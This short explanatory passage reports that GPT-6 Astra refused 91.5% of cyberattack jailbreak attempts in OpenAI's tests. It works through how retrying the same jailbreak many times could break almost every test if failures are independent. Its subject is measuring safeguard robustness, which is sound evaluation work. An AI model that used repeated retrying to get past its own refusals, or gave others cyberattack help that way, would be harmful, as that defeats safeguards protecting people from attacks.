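OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How well the model resists repeated tries depends on whether the same tests fail each time. Suppose the 91.5% figure comes from one response per test. If the same 8.5% of tests always fail and the rest never do, trying each test 100 times would still break only 8.5% of them. If every test has an independent 8.5% chance of failing on each try, 100 tries would break more than 99.9% of them.
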